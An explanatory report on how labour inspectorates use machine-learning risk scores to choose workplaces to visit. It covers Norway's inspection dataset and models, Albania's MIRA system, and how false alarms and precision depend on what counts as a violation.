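# AI-assisted selection of workplaces for labour inspection: risk flags, false alarms and inspectors' review

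## What does an inspectorate decide when it chooses which workplaces to visit?

Labour inspectorates are public bodies that check whether employers obey the law on safety, wages, working hours and employment contracts. Hardly any have enough staff to visit every workplace each year, so they have to choose. Some now use machine learning to make part of that choice. A program finds patterns in past inspection records that show which kinds of workplace tended to break the law, then uses them to rank other workplaces. A high ranking is a reason to look at a workplace, but it doesn't establish that the employer has done anything wrong.

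The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, set the international ground rules for inspection in a treaty, the *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)*. By May 2016, 145 states had ratified it, including Norway and Spain but not the United States, according to the list at the end of the ILO's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce*, the same text under its longer name. All member states of the European Union have ratified it, according to the ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026), a background paper for employment ministers.

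Under Article 3 of the convention, inspectors enforce the rules, advise employers and workers on how to meet them, and report abuses that no existing rule covers. Article 12 allows an inspector with proper credentials to enter any workplace liable to inspection, without notice and at any hour. Once inside, the inspector may question the employer and staff alone or in front of witnesses, demand the records that the law requires the employer to keep, and take samples of materials. The convention does not require prior suspicion for any of this, so it leaves the authority very free to choose which workplaces to visit, whether at random or in response to complaints.

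The convention also sets no fixed frequency for inspections. Article 16 calls for them "as often and as thoroughly as is necessary" to make the law effective.

Inspectors also largely decide what happens after a visit. Article 13 provides for orders to fix a defect by a deadline, or at once if the danger is imminent, and Article 17 lets inspectors warn or advise instead of starting proceedings. According to *Årsrapport 2025*, the annual report of Norway's labour inspection authority, Arbeidstilsynet, the authority issued nearly 19,450 orders to correct a problem in 2025 and stopped work because of imminent danger in 753 inspections. It imposed 574 fines and reported 18 cases to the police. Most violations therefore end in a correction rather than a punishment. A "violation" in an inspectorate's records can be a missing identity card or a worker on an unsafe roof.

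### Reactive and planned visits

Some visits start with an event outside the inspectorate, such as a worker's complaint or an employer's report of an accident or a case of occupational disease. The ILO's training module for inspectorates, *Policy and planning of labour inspection*, calls these visits reactive. Proactive, or planned, visits are part of the inspectorate's own annual programme. They include raids, campaigns on a single issue and return visits to check whether an employer has fixed an earlier problem.

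The United States counts planned inspections as "programmed" and the rest as "unprogrammed". The enforcement summary of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety inspectorate, lists 30,273 inspections for fiscal year 2025. Of these, 16,311 (54%) were unprogrammed: 6,664 followed complaints, 6,079 followed referrals, 909 followed deaths or catastrophes, and the rest were in a residual group. The other 13,962 were programmed. The programmed share varies considerably from year to year. It was 40% in 2020, during the pandemic, and almost 50% in 2024.

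The main reason not to rely only on complaints is that the workers with the most to complain about are often the least likely to do it, so an inspectorate that only answered complaints would see the least of their workplaces. The ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022), which do not bind states, give this as the reason to balance reactive and planned work. The ILO's paper for ministers names fear of retaliation as one barrier to complaining, and adds that the barriers are often greater for migrants whose legal status depends on a single employer.

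Planned visits also protect the people who do complain. Article 15 of the convention forbids inspectors to let an employer know that a complaint led to the visit. If every visit followed a complaint, the employer could work out from the inspector's arrival that someone had complained.

Complaints need prioritising too, because an inspectorate may be unable to investigate them all. The ILO suggests weighing the severity of the harm, the seriousness of the possible breach and the employer's record. A risk ranking can help with this, but it matters most for planned visits, where the authority starts from a register of every employer in the country and has no complaints to narrow the choice.

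### How few workplaces get a visit

By 17 February 2026 Arbeidstilsynet, Norway's labour inspection authority, had registered 14,380 inspections for 2025, and it expected a final count of about 14,500. Norway had almost 223,000 active establishments with employees. Dividing the registered inspections by the number of establishments gives 6.4%, which overstates the share of workplaces that inspectors visit in a year. About 2,100 of the inspections were at businesses with no registered employees, which are not among the 223,000. Excluding those inspections lowers the result to 5.5%. The true share is lower still, because an establishment visited twice adds two inspections to the count. The authority puts the share at about 5%, but that figure is too rounded to show how many of the visits were repeats.

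If the authority spread its visits evenly, visiting five per cent of workplaces a year would mean one visit to each every twenty years. The ILO considers that inspection can hardly be effective when planned visits are ten or more years apart. Norway's authority has been expanding, adding 140 full-time posts between 2020 and 2025 and carrying out 24% more inspections in 2025 than in 2021. It points out that the establishments it visited in 2025 had nearly 900,000 employees in total, so visiting a small share of workplaces can still matter to many workers.

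Inspectors visit American workplaces far less often. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* gives about 1,850 federal and state inspectors for more than 8 million worksites, or over 4,300 worksites for each inspector. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, puts the share that federal and state agencies together can visit at under 1% a year. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* repeats an estimate by the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, that inspectors can reach each workplace only once in 191 years, or roughly 0.5% of workplaces a year. The federation campaigns for more inspectors, but its figure is compatible with the blog's. The number of federal inspectors also fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to the Labor Department's inspector general, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency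 Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026).

The inspection rate is an average. Inspectors visit construction sites more often than small garages, and will never visit some quiet offices. When the rate is 5%, or under 1%, choosing where to go mostly means choosing which workplaces not to visit.

### Choosing without machine learning

An inspectorate could visit every workplace in turn. The ILO calls this method "mechanistic and flawed", despite its apparent fairness, because it treats all workplaces alike, whatever their size or danger. At Norway's rate of inspection, visiting them all would also take two decades.

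Most authorities narrow the field by sector. Arbeidstilsynet aimed its 2025 checks on muscle pain and mental strain at construction firms, hairdressers, private child welfare services, nursing homes and home care. It aimed its checks on pay and conditions at trades such as cleaning, transport, hospitality and van delivery. OSHA runs "emphasis programs" for known hazards such as heat, silica dust and falls. According to the ILO guidelines, announcing the target sectors in advance can be useful because some employers will then fix problems before anyone visits, but individual visits should still, as a rule, be unannounced.

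Inspectorates must then choose which hairdresser to visit, and many use some kind of rating to do so. The ILO's training module lists the usual factors: the size of the enterprise, the hazards on site, its record of compliance, how well it manages working conditions, whether it is new, and how long ago an inspector last came. For undeclared work, meaning paid work that an employer hides from the authorities, inspectorates compare databases. Tax, social security, company and vehicle registers can each contain signs that a business employs more people than it declares. Officials can weigh these signs by hand or have an algorithm do it. A machine-learning model therefore takes over one step of an older procedure, the weighing, and often uses much the same information.

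Other methods rely on people. *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024), a case study from EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, describes a mix of tip-offs, official reports and inspectors' own expertise. An inspector who has worked in the same district for years knows things that aren't in any register, such as which contractor reopens under a new name after each fine.

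Random selection is also useful, usually combined with another method. From 1999 to 2014, officials running OSHA's largest programme of randomised inspections, Site-Specific Targeting, listed the establishments that had the highest injury rates two years earlier and picked from that list at random. Conversable Economist gives one reason for the random step, which is that firms that cannot predict a visit have to stay somewhat alert. Random selection also lets researchers compare similar workplaces that were and were not inspected.

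Choosing workplaces by risk has well-known weaknesses, which the ILO describes without reference to machine learning. Risk is hard to measure, particularly for an inspectorate with a broad mandate. Workplaces that look safe wait longer and longer for a visit. The method also tends to rely on the assumption that a workplace stays the same after it is rated. A machine-learning model removes none of these difficulties, though it can update its ratings more often than a committee can. The ILO still says inspectorates should explore tools such as algorithms for planning work, provided that they consider privacy and let employers' and workers' organisations raise concerns.

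### How to count a system's mistakes

A model of this kind gives each workplace a *risk score*, usually its estimated probability of a violation. The authority sets a *threshold*, say 0.3, and the system puts a *flag* on every workplace with a score above it. Some flags will be wrong, and some violating workplaces will go without one. Take 100 workplaces, with invented numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
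|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 8 | 2 (missed cases) | 10 |
| No violation | 12 (false alarms) | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A *false alarm* is a flagged workplace without the violation that the flag predicted. A *missed case* is a violating workplace without a flag. Four percentages follow from the table:

- The *base rate* is the share of all workplaces with a violation: 10 of 100, or 10%.
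- *Precision* is the share of flagged workplaces with a violation: 8 of 20, or 40%.
- *Coverage*, which the machine-learning literature calls recall, is the share of violating workplaces with a flag: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of compliant workplaces with a flag: 12 of 90, or about 13%.

People often confuse the share of flags that are wrong with the share of compliant workplaces that are flagged. Here, 12 of the 20 flags are wrong, which is 60%, but those 12 workplaces are only 13% of the compliant ones. An employers' association could complain that most flags are false, the system's developer could answer that it does not flag 87% of compliant workplaces, and both would be right.

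The gap between the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong depends on the base rate. Suppose that 40 of the 100 workplaces broke the law, and that the system still flagged 80% of the violators and 13% of the rest. It would flag 32 workplaces correctly and 8 wrongly. The share of wrong flags would drop from 60% to 20%, even though the false positive rate stayed the same. An inspector therefore learns very little from the false positive rate alone about how far to trust a flag.

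Even with 60% of flags wrong, the flags work better than random selection. If inspectors visited 20 of the original 100 workplaces at random, they would find 2 violations on average, whereas visiting the 20 flagged workplaces finds 8. A visit to a compliant workplace still has some value, since advice is part of the inspector's job, but it uses up a visit that could have gone to a workplace with a violation.

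Coverage is the share of violators that the system flags, not the share that inspectors visit. An inspectorate with Norway's inspection rate can visit 5 of these 100 workplaces. If it picks 5 of the 20 flagged workplaces at random, it will find about 2 of the 10 violators, even though the system's coverage is 80%. It could also raise the threshold until only 5 flags remain, which would mean fewer false alarms but more unflagged violators.

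A real inspectorate can't fill in the whole table, because it learns very little about the workplaces it doesn't visit. Arbeidstilsynet found breaches and responded to them in 60% of its 2025 inspections. It warns that this share does not represent Norwegian workplaces in general, because it sends inspectors where it expects the need to be greatest. The 60% is therefore closer to the precision of the authority's whole selection process than to a base rate. To estimate the base rate, or the number of missed cases, the authority would have to use some of its visits to check workplaces that nobody had reason to suspect.

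## How do the systems rank workplaces, and who uses them?

Most of the work behind a risk score involves no machine learning. Analysts link the registers that describe employers, choose the outcome they want to predict, and describe each workplace as a row of numbers. They train a model on past inspections, test it on inspections left out of the training, and correct its scores so they can serve as probabilities. Then they sort the workplaces by score and give the top of the list to the people who plan or carry out visits.

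In *A Dataset for Efforts Towards Achieving the Sustainable Development Goal* (2022), Flogard and Mengshoel released the results of 63,634 inspections that Arbeidstilsynet, the Norwegian authority, carried out between January 2012 and June 2019. They then tried to predict those results with seven kinds of model. Flogard worked for the authority and Mengshoel for the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They ran the experiment to show how researchers could use the data, not to evaluate the tool that the authority uses to select workplaces.

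### Linking the registers

An inspectorate's own files hold the results of past visits, but other public bodies usually hold the payroll and turnover figures and may not share them. *Subgroup on alert mechanisms to identify undeclared work at an early stage* (Holubová and Bors, 2022) reports that 88% of the European enforcement authorities that answered a survey had electronic access to some data from other authorities. Only 4% had full access to all relevant data, and 29% could directly analyse only their own databases. Poland's labour inspectorate, for instance, had limited access to the tax authorities' turnover figures. Without turnover figures, an analyst can't check whether a firm's sales look too large for its declared staff, which is a standard warning sign of unregistered workers.

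Even good access to data may not be enough to plan a visit. Lithuania's inspectorate found its risk tool effective at detecting undeclared work only in hotels, restaurants and catering. In construction, the authorities sometimes had the address of the company's office but not of the site where its crew was working.

Belgium controls access to data through an exchange called the Crossroads Bank. An authority applies for particular data and states what it will use them for. Once authorised, it gets direct access, and nobody has to build a central copy.

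### Choosing what to predict

A model needs past cases with known outcomes, which in labour inspection usually come from finished inspections. The Norwegian inspections lasted one to four hours and followed a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A single "no" meant the workplace had broken at least one rule, and the inspection counted as a violation in the data. By this measure, inspectors found violations in 74% of the inspections.

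This outcome is narrower than "broke the law", because inspectors used 369 different checklists. Flogard and Mengshoel give the example of two metal product manufacturers. One inspector's checklist covered only chemicals and the firm's register of substances. The other's covered safety training, protective gear, noise and several other matters. Both firms failed their own checklist, but either might have passed the other's.

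The outcome is also broader than an authority might want, since one missing document counts the same as a dozen serious hazards. To protect the firms, Flogard and Mengshoel left out which rules each one had broken, so nobody can use the public data to train a model for serious violations alone. In its summary of risks in Norwegian working life, Arbeidstilsynet (2025) lists three goals set by its ministry: systematic prevention, decent pay and conditions, and the exposure of work-related crime. A model that predicts "any violation" may send inspectors to many firms that fall short on systematic prevention but to few where they could expose work-related crime.

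Other researchers have proposed ranking American workplaces by their injury records. Flogard and Mengshoel object that employers under-report injuries. A model trained on such records could give high scores to employers who report honestly and low scores to those who hide accidents.

Analysts also have to decide which past visits to use for training a model. Chicago's public health department has used a model since 2015 to schedule restaurant inspections, and trained it only on routine, unannounced visits. According to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), the department excluded visits that followed complaints to avoid bias. A model trained on complaint visits would partly predict where customers complain.

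### Features and training

The Norwegian data contain 575 features, or pieces of information a model can use, for each inspection. They include the workplace's industry, county and number of employees, and whether it appears in the registers of employers and of businesses that pay value-added tax. Most of the others are financial figures. The software needs numbers, so the county is converted into a set of columns, one for each county, with a 1 in the workplace's own column and a 0 in the rest. Blanks in the financial figures are replaced with 0, which is usually what a blank means.

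The features have to describe the workplace as it was at the time of the visit. If analysts took them from today's registers instead, the model might give high scores to bankrupt firms, even though some went bankrupt only after the inspection, and perhaps because of it. Arbeidstilsynet avoids this by saving a snapshot of the employer's details with each inspection. However, the features Flogard and Mengshoel describe do not include earlier violations, complaints or inspectors' impressions, all of which an experienced planner would want to know about.

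In training, a program weights the features to separate past inspections that found violations from those that did not. The best model in the Norwegian experiment, AdaBoost, used 200 simple decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no splits on the features. The program adds the trees one at a time, each time giving more weight to the inspections that the earlier trees got wrong. The score is a weighted vote of all 200 trees.

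Flogard and Mengshoel first reduced the number of features by keeping those whose averages differed most between violating and compliant workplaces, relative to how much the feature varied within each group. The highest-ranked were the age of the business, its number of employees, unpaid public fees, revenue, costs, industry and county. AdaBoost did worse when they chose features by another statistical test, whose top-ranked features were all financial. Facts such as size and location apparently contained information that the accounts did not.

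A model can do well on the inspections used to train it just by memorising their peculiarities. Flogard and Mengshoel therefore divided the data into five parts and ran the experiment five times, holding back a different part for testing each time. Each run used 72% of the inspections for training, 8% for setting the threshold and 20% for the test. They set the threshold at the median score so the model would flag roughly half of the workplaces.

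### How well the best model did

AdaBoost reached an AUC of 0.68, a precision of 0.84 and a coverage of 0.52. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the area under a plot of coverage against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating workplace has a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

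For every 1,000 inspected workplaces, the results work out as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 385 | 355 (missed cases) | 740 |
| No violation | 73 (false alarms) | 187 | 260 |
| Total | 458 | 542 | 1,000 |

Only 16% of the flags are false alarms, partly because 74% of all these workplaces had violations. An inspector who visited 100 flagged workplaces would find 84 violators, compared with 74 in 100 workplaces chosen at random. About 65% of the unflagged workplaces also had violations.

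Flogard and Mengshoel report that the odds of finding a violation rise from 3.16 to 5.25, an increase of 66%. But odds of 3.16 correspond to a base rate of 76%, and the base rate in their data is 74%. The correct starting odds are 0.74 divided by 0.26, or 2.85, so the model's gain is 84%, larger than they report. For planning, ten more violators per 100 visits is an easier figure to use.

AdaBoost's 458 flags covered 52% of the 740 violators. A perfect model could have covered only 62% with that many flags, and random selection would have covered 46%. AdaBoost therefore achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over random selection.

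Accuracy, the share of workplaces that a model classifies correctly, would be a poor guide here. AdaBoost's accuracy was 57%. Labelling every workplace a violator would be 74% accurate but useless for choosing which ones to inspect.

The choice of model made a large difference. GradientBoost, which also combines many decision trees, matched AdaBoost's precision and AUC but took more than five times as long to run. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. This may be due more to the set-up than to the method, because Flogard and Mengshoel used the financial figures in their original form, and logistic regression often performs poorly when some variables are large sums of money and others are only zeros and ones.

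An authority might do better than this, though there are also reasons to expect worse. Arbeidstilsynet had usually chosen these workplaces through a risk assessment, so the model had to improve on a selection that people had already made. An authority would also have features that the public data lack. And it would not flag half of all workplaces. If it had enough inspectors to visit 5% of them, it would start at the top of the list, where precision may well be higher than 0.84, though Flogard and Mengshoel report results for only one threshold.

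However, the researchers split the inspections into training and test data at random, not by date, so the model could use inspections from 2018 to predict results from 2013. An authority has to predict next year's results from this year's records. The same firm could also appear in both the training and test data, and outside researchers can't prevent this because the public version of the data leaves out the firms' identities. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Labour Inspection Efficiency via Machine Learning*, which includes this work, Flogard concludes that good accuracy was hard to achieve even with the best methods, and that tests on old data may not reflect performance in the field.

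Flogard and Mengshoel also tried to predict which of the 369 checklists the inspector had used. The best model was right about 9% of the time, compared with about 4% for always guessing the most common checklist. They doubt that this is accurate enough to be useful. They suggest that a system could offer inspectors several likely checklists to choose from, since more than one may suit the same workplace.

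### From scores to visits

The Norwegian experiment goes no further than flagging workplaces. Before an authority uses the scores as probabilities, it has to check their calibration, meaning whether they match how often inspectors find violations. About 30% of workplaces with a score near 0.3 should have a violation. If the true share is 50%, analysts can fit a correction on inspections they kept out of the training data.

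Calibration usually doesn't change the order of the list, so an authority that only wants to visit the top 500 workplaces may not need it. It matters when officials compare scores from different models, such as one for construction and one for restaurants, or when they weigh the probability of a violation against the harm it could do. Even a well-calibrated score is based on workplaces that inspectors have already visited, which may differ from the rest.

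The effect of a workplace's rank depends on how many workplaces the authority can visit. Chicago's health department uses its model to decide the order of routine restaurant inspections, without changing how often each restaurant is inspected. In a simulation, inspections in the model's order found restaurants with critical violations seven days earlier on average, and found 69% of them in the first half of the inspections. A wrongly low score only delays a restaurant's inspection, but it may leave a Norwegian workplace without a visit for many years.

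Inspectorates also differ in who receives the list. Spain's labour inspectorate, which has used its central anti-fraud tool since 2018, selects cases centrally and sends them to regional offices, which assign them to inspectors. In a Greek pilot, local inspectors received a list of high-risk companies and chose half of them using their own criteria. The Greek approach uses local knowledge but makes the results harder to interpret, because a good hit rate could be due to the list or to the inspectors' choices.

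### Norway's own selection tool

Norwegian work on ranking workplaces by machine learning dates back to at least October 2017, when Dahl, Søberg and Eskov presented *Risk-based labour inspection by means of machine learning* at an accident-prevention conference in Prague. Two years later, Dahl and a co-author described the tool of Arbeidstilsynet, the Norwegian labour inspectorate, in EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning*. According to EU-OSHA's summary of the article, the tool "appears to target high-risk companies with a significant degree of precision", and combining artificial and human intelligence is likely to be the best way to choose workplaces.

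Flogard and Mengshoel cite the same article for a stronger claim, that violations are "far more common" in the organisations that machine learning selects. Their own experiment found a more modest difference, 84% against 74%. The two results need not conflict, because the gap between the highest and lowest risk groups is naturally larger than the gap between flagged workplaces and the average, and the authority's tool may use better data or predict a different outcome. But "significant precision" gives no figure to compare with a base rate. A fair test would compare the share of visits that found a violation in each risk group with the share for visits that inspectors chose without the tool in the same sectors and year.

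The authority has since tried to collect better data from its inspections, which it hopes will help it prioritise workplaces in future. Ekle (2025), who works in its analysis section, describes a field in the case-management system for the inspector's assessment. This could fill one of the gaps in the public dataset, which records whether a firm failed its checklist but not what the inspector thought of the firm.

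Norway had a working tool by 2019, but it is unclear how much the tool influences visits in 2026. EU-OSHA does not mention machine learning in its 2024 summary of the Norwegian strategy.

### MIRA in Albania

Albania's inspectorate uses a model for most of its planning. Its system, MIRA (Matrix of Intelligence and Risk Assessment), combines case management with risk scores. The ILO developed it with the inspectorate and with European Union funding, mainly to find undeclared work. The work began in 2021, according to Drake (2024), who presented the system for the ILO at a United Nations meeting.

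*Data Mining and Machine Learning*, published by ESAP 2, the project that built MIRA, describes research that preceded the system. Ada Huibregtse, the ILO's chief technical adviser on the project, and Eleni Alogogianni of the Greek labour inspectorate used data from about 12,600 Albanian inspection visits in 2021 and 2022 to compare a machine-learning method with the red flags that the Albanian inspectorate had been setting by hand.

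Their method, associative classification, produces if-then rules. An invented example is "if a restaurant has fewer than five registered workers and opens late at night, then undeclared work is likely". The program keeps a rule only if it fits enough past visits and a large enough share of the workplaces it fits had the violation. A planner can read the rule that put a restaurant on the list and judge whether it makes sense, which isn't practical with a weighted vote of 200 decision trees.

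The project planned to launch the system in autumn 2023. In *AI provides innovative ways to improve compliance with labour laws*, Huibregtse describes it as working, with nine algorithms running at the same time. They use a business's size, type, location, industry, working hours and compliance record, as well as the season. The inspectorate carries out more than 12,000 inspections a year and collects over 100 variables in each. Huibregtse does not name the nine algorithms or explain how MIRA combines them, so it isn't clear whether planners still get rules they can read.

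The main published result is that machine learning was 30% better than the old red flags at predicting undeclared and underdeclared work. Drake gives the same figure as an increase in "predictive accuracy". Neither source says how well the old red flags predicted, so the figure could mean several things. If inspectors had found undeclared work in 20% of the workplaces with red flags, a relative gain of 30% would raise that to 26%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would raise it to 50%. If "accuracy" means the share of all workplaces that the model classifies correctly, the figure might be a poor guide to how many flags are right.

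Albana Kuka, who heads the inspectorate's risk analysis, says in Huibregtse's article that about 68% of the cases of informal employment that inspectors identify come from planned inspections. She calls this a noticeable improvement on unplanned inspections. The 68% is a share of the cases found, not of the planned visits, so it has to be compared with the share of visits that were planned. According to Huibregtse, the inspectorate plans 70% of its visits on the basis of MIRA. If these are the planned inspections that Kuka means, 70% of the visits produced 68% of the cases, and a planned visit was slightly less likely than an unplanned one to find a case.

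That doesn't show that MIRA fails. Kuka may be counting planned visits differently, and the other 30% of visits are a hard group to compare against. Huibregtse calls them random, but Drake says they are chosen "randomly or due to other grounds", which could include complaints. A complaint from a worker without a contract is strong evidence, and a model shouldn't be expected to do better than that. The inspectorate could settle the question by publishing separate hit rates for visits selected by MIRA, visits prompted by complaints and visits chosen at random.

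MIRA may be spreading. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists it as an activity in Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. These are the economies the ILO's project covers, and being listed does not show that inspectors there use MIRA to choose workplaces. The evidence of routine use comes from Albania.

The evidence also comes from the people who built the system. Huibregtse helped lead the project, co-wrote the study and wrote the article about the results. Alogogianni contributed to an earlier EU toolkit on data mining by De Wispelaere, Pacolet and colleagues (2021) and later wrote a doctoral thesis, *Interpretable machine learning for undeclared work prediction* (2024). In Norway, too, one of the dataset's two authors worked for the inspectorate. People with this background know the data best, but nobody from outside appears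 to have checked the Albanian figures.

### Rules, pilots and prototypes

Greece has a risk tool that does not use machine learning. As Holubová and Bors describe it, experts at the head office write a rule for each warning sign, give each rule a weight and combine the rules into a "scenario" for a particular area, sector or type of violation. In a pilot covering hotels, restaurants, catering and personal services, the warning signs included frequent hiring and firing, fines in the previous two years, many part-time workers and many changes to working hours.

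The inspectorate sent letters to the 400 riskiest companies in each sector and area. Some letters were a gentle nudge, some were a stronger one, and some announced an inspection. Inspectors then visited half of the companies, chosen by the local offices. In three of the four local departments, they detected more undeclared work than the year before. Employers in the pilot areas also declared more full-time contracts and more overtime than employers elsewhere in the country.

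These results are encouraging, but the comparison with the previous year does not show how much the ranking contributed, because the letters, the extra attention and the inspectors' own choices could each have played a part. By October 2022 the main obstacle to going further was that the inspectorate had too few specialists to analyse the millions of records from employers in the Greek employment database.

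Sweden's work environment authority built a prototype that ranks reports instead of workplaces. Employers must report serious accidents, and workers can report incidents anonymously. The software searches the text for details such as the number of people hurt, then gives inspectors a prioritised list to review. It was cheap to build because the authority started from language models the National Library had already trained, and needed only two digital experts and some powerful computers. In late 2022 the project was still checking whether its data were fit for use.

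The Swedish authority tested the prototype by having staff and software assess the same reports. Holubová and Bors call this a sufficient test of its validity, which seems too generous. Agreement with the staff shows that the software can copy their judgement, but not that the top-ranked reports came from the most dangerous workplaces.

Other countries had made less progress or have published less about it. In 2022, Germany's customs authority, which also looks for undeclared work, was preparing a new legal basis for combining the datasets it needed. Belgium presented its work on predicting undeclared work at the same European meeting as Greece and Sweden. In a paper on risk assessment, the European Platform tackling undeclared work (2021) lists OASIS, an anti-fraud organisation of the Belgian social inspection services. Many poorer countries first need a usable set of records. The ILO is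 discussing whether to extend LIFT, its database for recording inspections, to the Caribbean, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific in 2026–27. LIFT does not rank workplaces, but inspectorates need such records to train a model that does.

The United Kingdom divides labour enforcement between several bodies, three of which the government was preparing to merge into a Fair Work Agency. In *United Kingdom Labour Market Enforcement Strategy 2025 to 2026*, Beels (2025) ranks whole sectors by their risk of underpayment, exploitation and similar breaches, based mainly on the collective view of those three bodies. Construction is among the sectors at highest risk, even though the bodies had done little work there, partly for lack of resources. A model trained only on their past cases would have had few construction firms to learn from, but officials could still use their judgement to rank the sector.

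Britain's safety inspectorate, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses language models, programs that process and produce text, for a different purpose. Its chair, Sarah Newton, told the HSE's annual meeting in July 2025 that the models help it compare the hazards that cause construction incidents with the risks that inspectors commonly focus on, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE defends use of AI for protecting workers at AGM*. The HSE has since extended the analysis to industries where a single accident could be catastrophic. Newton described no scores for individual workplaces, but a mismatch between the main hazards and inspectors' focus would affect any system that did produce them. If inspectors mostly checked scaffolding while reversing vehicles caused most of the deaths, a model trained on their findings would rank the sites with the worst scaffolding highest.

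## What counts as a false alarm in a labour inspection?

The researchers in the Norwegian experiment counted any breach as a violation, and by that definition 16% of the flags were false alarms. If they had counted only serious breaches, the same flags and visits would have produced far more false alarms.

Suppose a system flags a restaurant for undeclared work and an inspector goes there one evening. The visit could end in any of these ways:

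| At the restaurant | In the records | Costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has registered all the staff and follows every rule | No violation | The inspector loses a visit that another workplace may have needed. The employer loses some working time. The staff lose nothing. |
| The owner has registered everyone, but one contract lacks a required detail | A violation, which looks as bad as any other unless someone records how serious it is | The inspector spends time on paperwork and the employer on a correction. The staff gain a little. |
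| The owner has registered everyone, but the meat slicer has no guard | A violation, on a subject that the flag did not predict | The inspector has extra work and the employer has to fix the slicer. The staff are safer. |
| An unregistered cook works there but has the evening off | No violation | The inspector loses a visit and may trust the next flag less. The employer keeps an illegal saving, and the cook still has no contract. |
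| The owner registered the cook last week | No violation | The inspector and the employer lose some time. The cook has already gained. |

The fully compliant restaurant is clearly a false alarm. The one with the unguarded slicer is also a false alarm, strictly speaking, because the flag predicted undeclared work, though few people would call that visit wasted. The one with the faulty contract is a hit if the authority wanted to find any breach of employment law, but a false alarm if it was looking for undeclared workers.

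The flag on the restaurant with the absent cook was correct, but anyone judging the system by the inspection records would count it as an error. The flag on the owner who registered the cook last week was correct when the authority drew up its list but out of date by the time the inspector arrived. In the records, both visits look the same as a visit to a compliant restaurant.

### How serious the findings are

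Norwegian inspectors rate their own visits, so the share that found any violation can be compared with the share that found a serious one. When Arbeidstilsynet, the labour inspection authority, introduced the rating form in 2017, inspectors used it to rate a business as high or low priority for another inspection. In February 2023 the authority added three questions about how well the choice of workplace suited the purpose of the visit, how serious the findings were overall, and how much time the case took compared with the inspector's average. Inspectors can skip any of these questions. They use the form for most on-site visits, but not for document-only checks and usually not for operations against work-related crime.

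Ekle (2025), in *Arbeidstilsynets inspektørvurdering*, analysed the answers for 2023 and 2024. Where the form allowed it, inspectors rated the time in 92% of visits, the choice of workplace in 89% and the seriousness in 83%. They had found at least one violation in 74% of the 19,435 visits that they rated for time. Of the 17,459 visits that they rated for seriousness, they called the findings less serious in 54%, serious in 41% and very serious in 5%. The hit rate therefore varies widely with the outcome:

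| What counts as a hit | Visits with a hit | Visits without |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 74% | 26% |
| An order to correct something | 54% | 46% |
| Serious or very serious findings | 46% | 54% |
| Very serious findings | 5% | 95% |

Counting only serious findings lowers the hit rate from 74% to 46%. The 46% is a share of all rated visits, including those that found no violation, so it should not be multiplied by 74%. Inspectors gave about 2,000 fewer ratings for seriousness than for time. Many of the missing ratings may come from visits that found no violation, because inspectors had little reason to rate seriousness there. If none of those 2,000 visits had serious findings, the hit rate would be 41%.

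People chose most of the visits behind these figures, so the figures don't measure any model's precision. But they give an idea of how much a model's precision could change if only serious breaches counted. If 46 of every 74 violators flagged in the Norwegian experiment had serious breaches, the model's precision would fall from 84% to about 52%, even though its ranking of workplaces stayed the same.

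Inspectors rate each visit as a whole, so a rating does not show which violation was serious. In the 4,596 rated visits where they checked workers' employment status, inspectors found employment-status breaches in 0% but called the overall findings serious or very serious in 38%. They also seem reluctant to use the top grade, since they stopped work because of imminent danger in 8% of visits but called the findings very serious in only 5%.

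An authority could instead count a flag as a false alarm when the inspector makes no formal response, since Norwegian inspectors decide for each violation whether one is needed. According to Arbeidstilsynet (2026), inspectors found violations in 68% of their 2025 visits on accident prevention and responded formally in 61%. In visits on muscle pain and mental strain, the shares were 84% and 74%. This test excludes the most trivial faults, but many orders still concern faults that inspectors consider less serious.

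The share of inspections that find any violation doesn't show how serious the violations are, as California's figures illustrate. In fiscal year 2024, its inspectors found no violation in 29% of safety visits, slightly better than the three-year national average of 33%, according to OSHA's *FY 2024 Follow-up Federal Annual Monitoring Evaluation (FAME) Report* (2025). But when they did find violations, they recorded an average of only about 0.7 per inspection in the group that includes serious, wilful and repeated ones, compared with 1.7 nationally, and 2.2 lesser violations, compared with 0.9. OSHA attributes the extra lesser violations to California's own rules, such as the duty to hold safety committee meetings, but the small number of serious ones remains unexplained.

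Inspectors rarely regard a visit where they find no violation as a mistake. In Norway, inspectors answered whether the workplace was well chosen for 17,578 visits and said yes for 96% of them, even though they found no violation in about a quarter of visits. Ekle cautions that inspectors often choose the workplaces themselves, so they are in effect confirming their own choice. Some of these answers may still be reasonable, because a hairdresser who turns out to follow every rule may have been worth checking. The answers would be more informative if someone else, or a program, chose the workplaces.

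### Violations on another subject

Norwegian inspectors start from a fixed checklist for each type of visit and record anything they add in a separate part. In 2025 the fixed checklist led to 67% of the orders from visits on muscle pain and mental strain, 73% from visits on cancer-causing chemicals and only 40% from visits on accidents. An evaluator who looked only at the fixed checklist would miss most of the orders from the accident visits.

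Most of these additions were close to the subject. An inspector on an accident visit may, for instance, add a check on a machine that the standard list leaves out. Only 63 of the 3,327 orders from accident visits (about 2%) concerned a different area of law, such as employment contracts, working hours or pay. An inspector who comes to check scaffolding may never ask to see a payslip, so the low figure doesn't show that nearly all the firms paid their workers properly.

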